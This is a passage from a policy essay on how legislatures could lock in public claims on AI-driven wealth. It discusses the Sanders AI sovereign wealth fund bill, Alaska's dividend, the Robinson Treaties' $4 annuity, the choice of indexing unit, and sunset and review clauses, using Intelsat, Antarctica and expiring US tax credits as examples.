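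No one would be legally entitled to the $1,030, either. The U.S. Senate text authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, but Congress would still have to approve the spending. It could choose cash payments, health care, education, housing or a mix. The bill would therefore secure public ownership much more firmly than an income for the couple.

The fund might also struggle to find the cash. It would hold shares, and under the bill no payout can require it to sell them. If the companies paid dividends worth 1% of their value, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person. To pay out the rest, it would have to choose to sell shares or press the companies for larger dividends, which would leave them less to invest. OpenAI and Anthropic may have little profit to distribute for some time. Zuckerman writes that both appear to have struggled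 to make a profit, taking in tens of billions in revenue while spending hundreds of billions of investors' money on computers and energy.

Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would not have paid for its shares, but the public would still own half of a less valuable industry. If the fund lost half its value, a 5% payout would fall to about $515 per person. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that share prices were historically high in August and that investment booms in canals, railways and the internet led to sharp corrections.

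The president would nominate seven commissioners from lists supplied by Congress, and the commissioners would vote the shares and appoint directors. The directors could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. The American Action Forum objects that suppliers would compete for political favour, and that directors with the same instructions in every boardroom would weaken competition. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rival companies, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. The worry is reasonable, since an owner of half of every AI company gains little when one takes customers from another. Non-voting shares would meet much of the objection but would not provide the control that Trammell and Ho consider valuable.

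The bill's most serious economic problem is probably that it would discourage investment. Taking half of the existing companies would not undo the investments they have already made, but the tax would also apply to companies that reach the threshold later. Someone who would put $100 into a start-up for an expected return of $150 might expect only $75 under the bill, and would keep the money or invest it elsewhere. Some critics predicted that companies would move abroad. The bill's official summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, describes rules to tax companies that move but keep their American management or most of their shareholders. Those rules would not stop an entrepreneur from starting a company in another country.

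Companies or their shareholders might also challenge the law as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows no progress on the bill since 18 June, when Sanders introduced it and it went to committee. Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. It will lapse when the present Congress ends in January and would then have to be reintroduced.

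### Voluntary stakes and the White House

In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund intended to give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to fund, but this is still far from a binding commitment.

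The sums under discussion are much smaller than in the Sanders bill. After more than a year of talks with White House officials, OpenAI reportedly offered the government 1% to 5% of its equity to start the fund (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that all the leading AI companies should give 5%, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

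A 5% stake in OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation in Stan (2026), *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*. If the fund paid out 5% of that each year, every American would get about $6. If all the companies in Sanders's estimate gave 5% instead of half, the payment would be about $103.

Gifts on this scale are easier to obtain because the companies are offering them and have no reason to sue. They could lead to a larger stake later, but they could also use up the leverage needed to get one. Anthropic's October commitment of 5% raises the same difficulty.

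President Trump has also shown interest, telling reporters on 5 June that making the public partners in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). His administration already holds shares in Intel and several other firms, but Stan notes that no legal mechanism existed for the broader plan. The Congressional Research Service wrote in August that no details had become public as of July. Zuckerman reports that economists on both the left and right have warned that a national wealth fund would mean more borrowing, because the government runs a deficit. Their warning applies to a fund that buys shares, but not to one that receives them as gifts or taxes.

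### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. In 2018 City, University of London put the average dividend at $1,159 and said it had helped make Alaska the most equal American state. An equal payment reduces inequality because $1,000 adds 10% to a $10,000 income but only 0.1% to a $1 million one. However, a payment this small cannot explain much of the difference between states.

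The dividend has also been unpredictable. The U.S. Senate bill, which cites Alaska as a model, lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Much of the change came from decisions about how to divide the money, as the fund did not lose two-thirds of its value in those years.

Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, but not the dividend paid to residents. For decades the state followed a formula that gave residents part of the fund's earnings. Then oil revenue collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's payment. A senator and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the state's supreme court ruled against them, holding that the legislature has to approve the dividend each year like other spending. Legislators now weigh the dividend against schools and other services, and argue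 about its size nearly every year.

Alaska's fund has more than $89 billion in assets, according to the summary of the Sanders bill. A 5% payout would be about $4.5 billion, or roughly $6,000 for each of Alaska's 740,000 people, so the $1,000 dividend in 2025 was about a sixth of that. Residents still benefited from much of the rest, because it paid for services in a state with no personal income tax. But someone who needed cash for rent could not take a larger dividend instead. If Congress gave people only a sixth of a 5% payout from Sanders's fund, each would receive about $170 a year instead of $1,030.

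Alaska's politicians have left the Permanent Fund's capital in place for half a century, and nobody has managed to abolish the dividend. But they cut the dividend even though most recipients still had wages, votes and other leverage. This suggests that public ownership is easier to protect than a payment legislators must approve each year. A larger entitlement may be easier to defend than Alaska's dividend, however. Many Alaskans could accept a smaller dividend because they did not live on it, and some preferred the cut to paying an income tax. People who needed the money for rent would probably fight much harder to keep it, as American pensioners have done with Social Security.

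## The unit in which an entitlement is fixed

A legislature that promises a floor or a share has to state the amount in some unit, and the wrong unit can make the promise worthless even if no one repeals it. Canada, for example, has paid one group of people $4 a year each since 1875.

### Four dollars a year

In 1850 the Anishinaabe of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded their territories to the Crown. In return, the two Robinson Treaties let them keep reserves and hunting and fishing rights, and promised annual payments for ever. The Lake Huron group would receive £600 a year, or about $1.70 a person, and the Lake Superior group £500, or about $1.60 a person. Unlike other treaties of the time, these also had an "augmentation clause", which said the government would increase the annuity from time to time if the land produced enough for it to pay more without making a loss. Each person's payment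 was not to exceed £1, then about $4, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order".

The government raised the payment to $4 in 1875 and never raised it again, although it collected revenue from the territory's mines, forests and rivers. Even at 2% inflation, money loses 95% of its purchasing power in 150 years. Officials kept the promise in form by continuing to pay the $4, but in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada held that leaving the payment at $4 was a dishonourable breach. National Magazine quotes the judgment as saying the Anishinaabe had been left with an "empty shell of a treaty promise". The $4 was only a "soft cap", so whenever the Crown could afford more, it had to decide whether to pay more and how much, and courts could review its decision.

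The Lake Huron nations had already settled their claim for past payments for $10 billion, half from Canada and half from Ontario. The Lake Superior nations asked for about $35.7 billion, and when talks failed in January 2025 the two governments set the sum at $3.6 billion. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice upheld that amount in February 2026 in *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)*. Six of the twelve Lake Superior nations have received their shares. Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg, one of the other six, tells its members in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that their share is on hold until the nation settles a separate claim to its land.

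The treaties had two faults. They named a sum of money, and they left any increase to the Crown, which would have to pay it. The Crown also kept the accounts, and for most of the period it did not work out what the territory earned. The Anishinaabe had little power to insist, and from 1927 to 1951 it was an offence to raise money for such claims without the government's permission.

Later treaties did not even promise an increase. *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity* (Farrell, 2026) reports on a July lawsuit by the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation, whose members still get the $5 a year set in 1899. Several other nations are also suing over the failure to index their annuities, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026).

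Courts can repair such a promise late, but they then need a unit for valuing past revenues. The experts in the Lake Superior case proposed several interest rates for converting old revenues into present money. A dollar that the Crown withheld in 1875 grows to about $2,300 by 2025 at 5.3% a year and to about $34,000 at 7.2%. Estimates of what the Crown gained from the territory included $11.2 billion and $56.9 billion, and the choice between those two rates explains much of the gap.

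### A basket that costs five times as much

The usual way to protect a fixed sum from inflation is to raise it with consumer prices. This works well when most prices move roughly together, but AI might make some things almost free and leave others scarce.

Take a person who spends $6,000 a year on housing and $6,000 on everything else. Housing becomes ten times as expensive, and the price of everything else falls by nine-tenths. The same basket now costs $60,000 + $600 = $60,600, about five times as much as before. A price index that follows this exact basket would report the increase correctly:

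0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.05

A geometric index, which multiplies price changes instead of adding them, would report no inflation at all:

10^0.5 × 0.1^0.5 = 1

The second formula assumes that people buy more of what has become cheaper. Under that assumption, this person would still spend $6,000 on each half of the budget, renting a tenth as much home and buying ten times as much of everything else. Economists have good reasons to allow for substitution between goods like beef and chicken, but nobody can live in a tenth of a flat. The main American index uses geometric averages only within narrow categories, and does not use them for rent. The chained index, which Congress has used since 2018 to adjust income tax brackets, also allows for substitution between categories.

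An official index is also based on average spending. If households as a whole spend only a fifth of their budgets on housing, a fixed-basket index rises to 2.08, and an entitlement of $12,000 rises to $24,960. That would be ample for a homeowner without a mortgage, but the couple in the rented flat would have to move.

New products are even harder to measure. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus calculated what people had paid for the same amount of light, from oil lamps to fluorescent bulbs. Conventional indexes had tracked the prices of candles, fuel and lamps, so they missed most of the improvement in lighting. He estimated that since about 1800 they had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of roughly a thousand. An entitlement tied to such an index would rise too fast, at the payers' expense.

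Statisticians now try to correct for quality, which can hurt recipients instead. If an AI tutor becomes a hundred times better and its price stays the same, a statistician may reasonably record a steep fall in the price of tuition. The couple's children would benefit from the better tutor, but the couple would still owe the same rent.

William Baumol's "cost disease" explains why some prices rise faster than others. A string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. When other industries become more productive and raise wages, orchestras have to pay more to keep their musicians, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. The same has happened with teaching and nursing. AI could end this form of cost disease by replacing nurses or pushing wages down, but well-placed land would still become relatively expensive.

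### What each unit would pay

Suppose output per person rises from $100,000 to $500,000 while wages per person fall from $60,000 to $30,000. Capital income per person then rises from $40,000 to $470,000. Prices change as in the basket example. The entitlement starts at $12,000, whichever unit the legislature chooses.

| Unit | Payment afterwards | Part of the original basket it buys |
|---|---|---|
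| Money | $12,000 | 20% |
| Consumer prices, with a fifth of average spending on housing | $24,960 | 41% |
| Average wages | $6,000 | 10% |
| Output per person | $60,000 | 99% |
| Capital income | $141,000 | 233% |
| The basket itself | $60,600 | 100% |

A fixed sum of money protects mainly the payer, who knows exactly what the promise will cost. It loses value under inflation, which a government can cause by creating too much money.

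Linking the payment to consumer prices protects an average standard of living. But a government can weaken that protection without visibly cutting the payment, by switching to another index. In 2011 Britain switched the yearly increases in public-sector pensions from its retail price index to its consumer price index, which usually rises more slowly. If the gap is 0.75 percentage points a year, a pension is about 14% lower after twenty years than it would have been.

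Average wages have been a generous unit for most of the past century, because they usually rose faster than prices. American Social Security uses them to calculate a new retiree's pension. But they would fall just when people needed the entitlement. The effect also depends on whom the average counts. If nine people earn $40,000 and a tenth earns $200,000, the average is $56,000. If the nine lose their jobs, the average among those still working rises to $200,000. An entitlement tied to pay per worker would more than triple, while one tied to pay per adult would fall by almost two-thirds. A legislature that wrote only "average wages" would leave the choice between them to whoever interpreted the law.

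Tying an entitlement to output per person protects people against a fall in labour's share of income, but not against a slump. Output also depends on where companies record their business, and they can easily move software between countries. Irish output grew by about 25% in 2015, largely because multinational firms moved assets such as patents into the country. An entitlement tied to Irish output would have grown by about as much, though most residents' incomes changed little that year, and would have fallen again if the firms had moved the assets out.

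Capital income keeps up best in the example, and Growiec and colleagues favour tying a basic income to it. The weakness of using capital income is that the payers calculate it. In the Lake Superior case, Canada and Ontario worked from the same historical records. Canada accepted the nations' estimate that the Crown had gained $11.2 billion, while Ontario, which counted far more expenses, arrived at $2.7 billion. Ontario's experts had earlier put the figure at minus $4.2 billion. The two governments chose such different percentages that, with some additions, both arrived at $3.6 billion, which the judge called an "unexplained coincidence". A percentage of profits means little until somebody independent decides what counts as a cost. A percentage of sales would be cruder but would leave less to argue about.

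The state could also promise the goods themselves, such as a home or medical care. The provider, rather than the recipient, then bears the risk that housing becomes ten times as expensive. But people's needs change. A list of essentials from 1985 would have included a telephone line but no internet connection. The provider can also save money by letting quality fall or waiting lists grow, which is harder to prove in court than a missing payment.

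### Computing power

In 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a newer unit, computing power. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him wondering whether the future might look more like "Universal Basic Compute" than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. People would then own part of the productivity instead of receiving dollars. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

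The missing detail matters because the value of a fixed quantity of computing power would change very differently from the value of a fixed share. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a yearly allowance that sells for $12,000 today will sell for $375 in ten years. The recipient could still use it for as much computing as before, but selling it would no longer cover the rent. A fixed percentage of all computing power would provide more computing as companies built more data centres. It might hold its value very well if hardware becomes the scarce factor, as Growiec and colleagues expect.

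A slice of one company's model is riskier than either. A competitor could make the model obsolete, and the company could decide how much work a unit of its computing power performs. Most recipients would also want to sell, probably to a few large buyers and possibly to the company that issued the slices, which would expose them to hold-up. The proposals that Growiec and colleagues survey include state-issued compute permits, which would at least stop companies from defining the unit.

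An allowance of computing power would protect people's access to AI systems, which money might not. If these systems gave the best legal and medical advice and their owners rationed access, the allowance would let the couple consult one in a dispute with their landlord. This is a good reason to guarantee some access, but not to denominate a whole income in computing power.

### Corn rents and gold clauses

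Landlords and lenders tried to protect long-term payments from inflation centuries before anyone compiled a price index. In 1576 Parliament required the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge to take a third of the rent on their leases in corn, meaning wheat and malt, or in cash at the current market price. Two hundred years later, Adam Smith reported in *The Wealth of Nations* that the corn third commonly brought in nearly twice as much as the other two-thirds. A farm that originally paid £30 would still pay £20 in fixed money rent, but its corn rent would have risen from £10 to nearly £40.

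Corn was a good unit partly because the tenants grew it, so when its price raised the rent, it raised their income too. The colleges also owned the land and could refuse to renew a lease. But fixing rents in corn protected the colleges' ability to buy bread, not their share of a growing economy. Cheap imported grain drove the price of English wheat down by more than half between the early 1870s and the 1890s, while wages held up much better.

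Before 1933, many American bonds and mortgages promised repayment in gold coin of a fixed weight, so that the government could not reduce the debt by devaluing the dollar. Debts with such clauses exceeded a year's national output. Congress cancelled the clauses in June 1933, and in January 1934 President Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35. Had the clauses still applied, a borrower who owed $1,000 would have had to repay $1,693, during a depression that had already cut most borrowers' incomes. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation for private contracts by five votes to four. For the government's own bonds, the Court held that Congress had no right to break its promise, but it awarded the bondholder nothing because he had not shown a loss. Consumer prices had fallen since 1929, so the dollars he was owed still bought at least as much as when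 he lent them.

The Court does not seem to have robbed the creditor, but the case shows the risk of relying on a clever unit. The gold clause failed because debtors owed the most under it when they could least afford to pay, and because they greatly outnumbered the creditors. An entitlement to AI wealth might have more creditors than debtors, since it could be owed to a whole population. It would still be safer in a unit that rises when the payers' income does, as corn did.

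### Shares in national output

Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale, has long proposed securities with this property. In a version he developed with Mark Kamstra, the government would sell "trills", each paying its holder one-trillionth of the country's gross domestic product every year. An American trill would now pay a little over $30. They meant trills to serve as government debt whose cost would fall along with tax revenue in a recession, and as a way for savers to keep up with the economy.

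A legislature could give trills away instead. With American output at $30 trillion, 400 trills would pay a person $12,000 a year. Giving 400 to each of 340 million people would commit 13.6% of output, and each person's payment would grow to $60,000 if output rose fivefold. Because investors would trade trills, their price would reflect expected growth. However, recipients who needed cash could sell their trills cheaply, as Russians sold their vouchers, unless the law prevented such sales.

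A government that owes payments tied to output also measures that output. Argentina issued securities in 2005 and 2010 that paid out only if growth passed a threshold. In 2014 its statisticians adopted a new base year, which lowered reported growth for 2013 from about 4.9% to about 3%, just below the threshold, so Argentina paid nothing. Investors could sue in London because the contracts were under English law, and in 2023 a court there ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. A citizen with a domestic entitlement would have to sue in the courts of the state that had changed the figures.

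The AI researcher Beren Millidge has raised a more basic difficulty, which is that a rapidly changing economy is hard to index. He is discussing people who hope to stay prosperous by owning a little of everything through an index fund. An investor who held a share of every landed estate in England in 1780 would have missed most of the wealth that cotton mills and railways later created. Today's index funds hold shares in listed companies, but much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's early growth happened while they were private and few people could invest in them directly.

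Trills partly solve this problem, because national output includes what new companies produce as soon as they produce anything, and nobody has to pick those companies in advance. The same is true of a tax on all capital income. Even so, a statistician comparing 2026 with a fully automated 2046 would have to value products with no earlier equivalent. Production might also move abroad or into space, where the country's GDP would not include it. Any formula will probably be wrong in some way that its designers did not foresee.

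### A named body with a stated purpose

The alternative is for a law to state the entitlement's purpose and let a commission choose the unit. The law could require, for example, that every resident be able to rent a decent home, eat well, see a doctor and take part in ordinary life. The commission would set the payment each year and could change the unit when it no longer served that purpose. Britain's Low Pay Commission, whose members come from business, unions and universities, has advised the government on the minimum wage in a similar way since the late 1990s. In the basket example, a commission could see that rents had risen tenfold and raise the payment to $60,600, regardless of the official index. It might also conclude that building homes would cost less.

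The Robinson Treaties show that a purpose can help revive an entitlement but may achieve little alone. The Supreme Court could revive the augmentation clause after 149 years because it read the clause as a promise to share the wealth of the land. Had the treaties promised only $4, the judges would have had much less basis for doing so. But the clause set no date for a review, gave the decision to the payer and set no default if the payer never decided. A better law would give the decision to a body separate from the treasury, require it to publish its reasons every year, and raise the payment automatically with output if that body failed to act.

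Discretion would remain a weakness, because courts hesitate to replace an official's judgement with their own. In the 2026 ruling, the judge found that Ontario's treatment of expenses could not be justified. She still left the $3.6 billion unchanged, a tenth of what the nations had asked for, because the total fell within a range of honourable results.

A commission also depends on whoever appoints its members and pays its staff. While voters still have leverage, a government that packed the commission with its friends might lose an election over it. If that leverage disappears, the government could appoint members who will keep lowering their estimate of what a decent life costs. Bankes (2024), a commentary on the Restoule ruling, highlights the judges' remark that the Crown had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'". A formula requires less trust than a commission, so a legislature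 that doubts its successors may prefer a crude legal minimum, tied to output, that the commission can add to but not cut.

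## Agreements that expire or are renegotiated on schedule

A legislature that is unsure of the unit, percentage or tax it has chosen can set a date to reconsider it. A sunset clause ends a rule on that date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause only schedules a review, and the rule continues if lawmakers can't agree on a change. Under an interim agreement, the parties accept provisional terms while they negotiate permanent ones. With scheduled renegotiation, they settle terms for a few years at a time, as unions and employers do.

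Sunset clauses and review clauses differ most when talks fail. If a token tax had a sunset clause and the legislature deadlocked, the tax would expire and households would lose the payments it funded. With a review clause, the tax and the payments would continue, however badly the tax was working.

MacAskill worries that AGI could make commitments binding indefinitely. In *How to Make the Future Better*, published by Forethought in August 2025, he proposes that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation after a set period, such as 20 years, an idea he traces back to Thomas Jefferson. The period could also be measured in computation, because very fast AI progress might bring centuries of change within 20 years.

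Suppose a law expires once the country's data centres have done 1,000 times as much computation as they did in the law's first year. If annual computation doubles every year, the law lasts ten years. If it triples, the law lasts seven. But the companies that own the data centres could then bring a renewal forward or delay it by changing how fast they build.

MacAskill thinks temporary commitments are most attractive when nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well. His examples are the rights of AI systems, the use of resources in space, and the governance of a project to build AGI. He doesn't apply the argument to household incomes, where the recipients may have much less power by the time the agreement is up for renewal.

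### Intelsat, 1964–1973

MacAskill's example of a successful temporary agreement is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. In the early 1960s the United States was far ahead of its allies in satellite technology. Comsat, a private company that Congress created in 1962, at first wanted to own the whole network and lease channels to other countries. European governments refused because this would have given Comsat a monopoly. But they could not build a rival network soon, and the US government wanted a network in orbit before the Soviet Union had its own. The Europeans therefore accepted a system that Comsat would dominate, on condition that the terms were temporary.

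Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the 1964 terms, which gave each member a share of the votes equal to its share of the costs. Comsat, which also managed the system, began with 61%. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% between them, so Comsat's share could not fall below about half. On important matters, a majority had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat therefore needed a few allies, but the other members could not decide anything important without it.

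The agreement included a timetable for its replacement. A committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had three months to call a conference. The Europeans also obtained minimum conditions for the permanent agreement. It had to protect members' investments, admit any country in the International Telecommunication Union, and give every member a chance to help set general policy.

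Abbott Washburn led the American delegation for most of the talks on Intelsat's permanent agreement, which he described in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Leonard Marks, the delegation's first chairman, had expected to finish in one meeting, but agreement took 27 months. Intelsat had grown from 11 countries to 69 by the time the conference opened. The permanent agreement, which came into force in February 1973, limited any member to 40% of the votes on the governing board. Comsat therefore lost its veto, but it kept running the satellites under a six-year contract. Members also won the right to set up regional networks, and Intelsat could only advise them not to.

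Both sides benefited. The United States had a satellite in service by 1965, years before it could have settled a permanent treaty. The other countries got immediate access to the network and a fairer share of control later. By 1985 Intelsat had 110 members, and Washburn said none had asked to amend the agreement.

The temporary terms attracted the other countries because they expected to have more bargaining power at the next negotiation. They were right, because by then European firms had learned to build satellites and dozens of new members wanted a say. Comsat knew that its share of the traffic would shrink, which made its veto less valuable. Households negotiating with AI companies would probably have most of their leverage at the start, as Comsat did. If so, the companies, rather than the households, should prefer an interim deal.

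### Antarctica's thirty-year review

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 without knowing what minerals lay under the ice. Forethought suggests that a provision for review after 30 years may have made the treaty possible. The treaty does not expire, but from June 1991 any government entitled to vote at its meetings could call a review conference (United Nations, *The Antarctic Treaty*, 1961). A change would take effect only if all the voting governments ratified it. If they had not all ratified it within two years, any member could give two years' notice and leave.

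No government has ever called the review conference that the Antarctic Treaty allowed from 1991, but the date still influenced events. *Polar Prospects*, a 1989 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said that 1991 was probably less important than some people believed, but that settling rules on mining beforehand would help show that the treaty worked. A 1988 agreement would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the treaty's members agreed to ban mining.

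The ban on mining in Antarctica will continue after 2048 unless governments agree to lift it, though many people think it expires that year. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains that a government can ask for a review from 2048, but lifting the ban would need the consent of all 26 countries that had voting rights when they adopted it. *The Antarctic Treaty*, from ASOC, an alliance of environmental groups, adds that a binding legal framework for mining would have to replace the ban.

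The ban on mining in Antarctica is weakened by a right to withdraw if an agreed change fails to take effect, which the United States insisted on. Daily Maverick warns that the ban is not immune to pressure. So far there has been little, since nobody has found a way to make money from mining there. A rule that denied companies a large part of their profits would face much more pressure.

### Renegotiating with less leverage

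Suppose, as in the earlier bargaining example, that people can get 40 a year if they bargain today but only 5 a year if they bargain in five years. They could sign a five-year agreement now and renegotiate when it expires, or accept 25 a year for ten years.

| Arrangement | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Ten-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renegotiate after five years | 40 a year | 5 a year | 225 |
| Fix the payment for ten years | 25 a year | 25 a year | 250 |

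The fixed deal pays people 25 more, and the gap grows with time. Over twenty years, they would get 500 from a fixed deal and 275 from one renegotiated every five years.

In effect, households that accept the fixed deal lend the owners 15 a year for five years and get back 20 a year for the next five. The owners would also prefer the fixed deal if they discounted future money by more than about 6% a year, as companies that need cash now to build data centres could well do. But the owners may refuse to repay, and by year six households would have little means to make them.

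The result also depends on leverage being fairly sure to collapse. If *q* is the chance that people can still obtain 40 a year after five years, renegotiating brings an average of 225 + 175*q*, which exceeds 250 if *q* is above one-seventh. A household with savings might reasonably take that gamble, but the couple in the rented flat probably should not, because 5 a year might not pay their rent.

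Forethought adds that a known expiry date can start a race, because each side wants to be as strong as possible when talks reopen. The original deal may break down before then. Suppose that by year five the owners and people together produce 100, and the owners could produce 80 alone without any special effort. An equal split of the gain from cooperating would then give people 10 a year. If the owners bought machines that let them produce 90 alone, people would get 5. Over a five-year deal the owners would save 25, so they would be willing to pay almost that much for machines that added nothing to total output. People might likewise pay into a strike fund that they would not otherwise need.

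One way to limit the damage is to negotiate over different resources at different times. Forethought suggests that rival powers might agree only on resources likely to be useful within about 20 years and commit to negotiating over the rest later. Households could similarly settle their claim on companies' profits on Earth now and leave resources in space for later. They would still be weaker when they negotiated over space, but they would not be risking their income.

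### What Congress renewed and what it let lapse

Expiring tax cuts and benefits in American law provide a rough test of who keeps a temporary benefit. Congress often sets expiry dates because of a Senate budget procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill only if it doesn't add to deficits beyond a set period, usually ten years. An early expiry also makes a bill look cheaper. So most of these dates have had little to do with learning from experience.

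| Provision | Due to end after | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax cuts of 2001 | 2010 | Extended for two years, then mostly made permanent |
| Individual tax cuts of 2017 | 2025 | Mostly made permanent in July 2025 |
| Expanded child tax credit | 2021 | Lapsed |
| Enhanced health-insurance subsidies | 2022 | Extended to 2025, then lapsed |

The child tax credit had been worth up to $2,000 per child, but the poorest families could not get the full amount. For 2021 Congress raised it to $3,000, or $3,600 for a child under six, and paid it in full even to parents who earned nothing. On the Census Bureau measure that counts taxes and benefits, child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021. After the increase expired, it rose to 12.4% in 2022, close to its level before the pandemic. The loss of the larger credit was not the only cause, because the government's pandemic cheques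 had stopped as well.

Congress later made the $2,000 credit permanent and raised it to $2,200, but kept the link to earnings. With no income, the couple would have received at least $6,000 for their two children in 2021, but they would get nothing under the present rules. Congress has therefore dropped the part of the benefit that most resembles an entitlement, the payment to parents with no earnings.

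The health subsidies reduced premiums for people who buy their own insurance under the Affordable Care Act, such as gig workers, farmers and hairdressers. Healthcare Dive reports that average premiums after subsidy rose from $113 a month in 2025 to $178 in 2026. Many people also seem to have moved to plans that cover less. The average deductible, the amount patients pay before insurance starts to cover costs, rose by about $1,000, according to *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026) by KFF, a health-policy research group.

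By February, enrolment had fallen from 22.1 million to 19.2 million. Swenson's *Millions drop Obamacare health coverage after subsidies expire and costs rise* (2026) reports that the government attributed the fall to its measures against fraudulent enrolment, while health analysts blamed the higher premiums. The analysts have the better evidence. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted that renewing the subsidies would mean two million more enrollees in 2026, according to HFMA, an association of health-finance professionals. New Mexico replaced the lost subsidies in full, and KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) found it was the only state where enrolment did not fall. Fraud controls may still explain part of the drop elsewhere.

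### Did the beneficiaries' power decide it?

These cases seem to support the view that powerful groups keep temporary benefits and weak ones lose them. The tax cuts gave most to people with high incomes, who vote more often and give more to campaigns. Poor children can't vote, and their parents vote less than average.

But the richest Americans lost part of their tax cut in January 2013. Congress made the 2001 cuts permanent for most taxpayers but let the top rate go back up from 35% to 39.6% for single people with taxable incomes above $400,000. Whether a cut survived seems to have depended more on how many voters would notice losing it than on how wealthy they were. The 2017 law fits this pattern. It made the cut in the corporate tax rate permanent from the start but put an expiry date on most cuts for individuals, perhaps because its drafters expected voters to insist on renewing their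 own.

Party control is a simpler explanation for some of the outcomes. In 2025, Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, and they renewed their own tax cuts and let the Democrats' health subsidies lapse. In late 2021, Democrats needed all fifty of their senators to extend the child credit, and one of them, Joe Manchin, refused. But party control does not explain why a Democratic president signed both the extension of the 2001 tax cuts and the law that made most of them permanent.

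Cost does little to explain why Congress let these benefits lapse but kept the 2017 tax cuts. Keeping the health subsidies would have cost about $350 billion over ten years, around a tenth of the cost of keeping the tax cuts. Time may have mattered more for the child credit, which families received monthly for only half a year, hardly long enough to plan their lives around it. But the health subsidies lapsed even after five years. Many voters also dislike paying people who don't work, and Congress had passed both benefits as emergency help during the pandemic.

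The history of the health subsidies suggests that the outcome may also depend on what the law does if Congress fails to act. The original subsidies of 2010 had no expiry date. In 2017 Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency and tried to repeal much of the law, but they fell one vote short in the Senate and the subsidies survived. The enhanced subsidies were set to expire, so in 2025 their opponents could end them without passing anything. Senate Democrats blocked government funding for 43 days to demand a renewal and did not get one. The beneficiaries were similar in both years, but only the expiring benefit was lost. The comparison is imperfect because repeal would have taken away much more and so provoked more resistance.

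Four cases are too few to separate all these causes. The health subsidies helped fewer than one American in ten. A payment to every adult would have far more recipients, so its renewal might go more like that of the tax cuts. But if recipients had lost leverage by the renewal date, they would be better off with a law that continued unless someone repealed it.

### Repairs and what they cost

A legislature can reduce these dangers and still leave room for revision. The simplest way is to let the existing payment continue if talks fail, just as Antarctica's mining ban would. This default works only if the existing terms are good. Intelsat's interim terms also stayed in force until the members replaced them, so Comsat kept its veto for three years past the target date. A favourable default also gives recipients a reason to reject any change. If output halved, the companies might be unable to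 afford the old payment, and households could still refuse to lower it. The legislature could instead send a deadlock to an independent arbitrator, but both sides would have to trust the arbitrator.

One-way revision rules would let a simple majority raise the payment but require, say, two-thirds to cut it. Social Security has a mild form of this rule. Its payments rise with consumer prices but do not fall with them, so they stayed the same in 2010 and 2011 after prices had dropped. A stronger rule would have to be in the constitution, since a later legislature could repeal an ordinary law by simple majority.

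A rule like this can make lawmakers cautious. Suppose they don't know whether the country can afford to pay each adult $10,000 or $20,000 a year. If they could easily correct a mistake, they might start at $15,000. If they could raise the payment but not cut it, they would probably start at $10,000, and each adult would receive $5,000 less a year until lawmakers learned what the country could afford. Lawmakers may also be unable to fund an increase. California's constitution has required a two-thirds vote to raise state taxes since 1978. In a state with such a rule, a simple majority could promise a larger entitlement but not raise the taxes to fund it.

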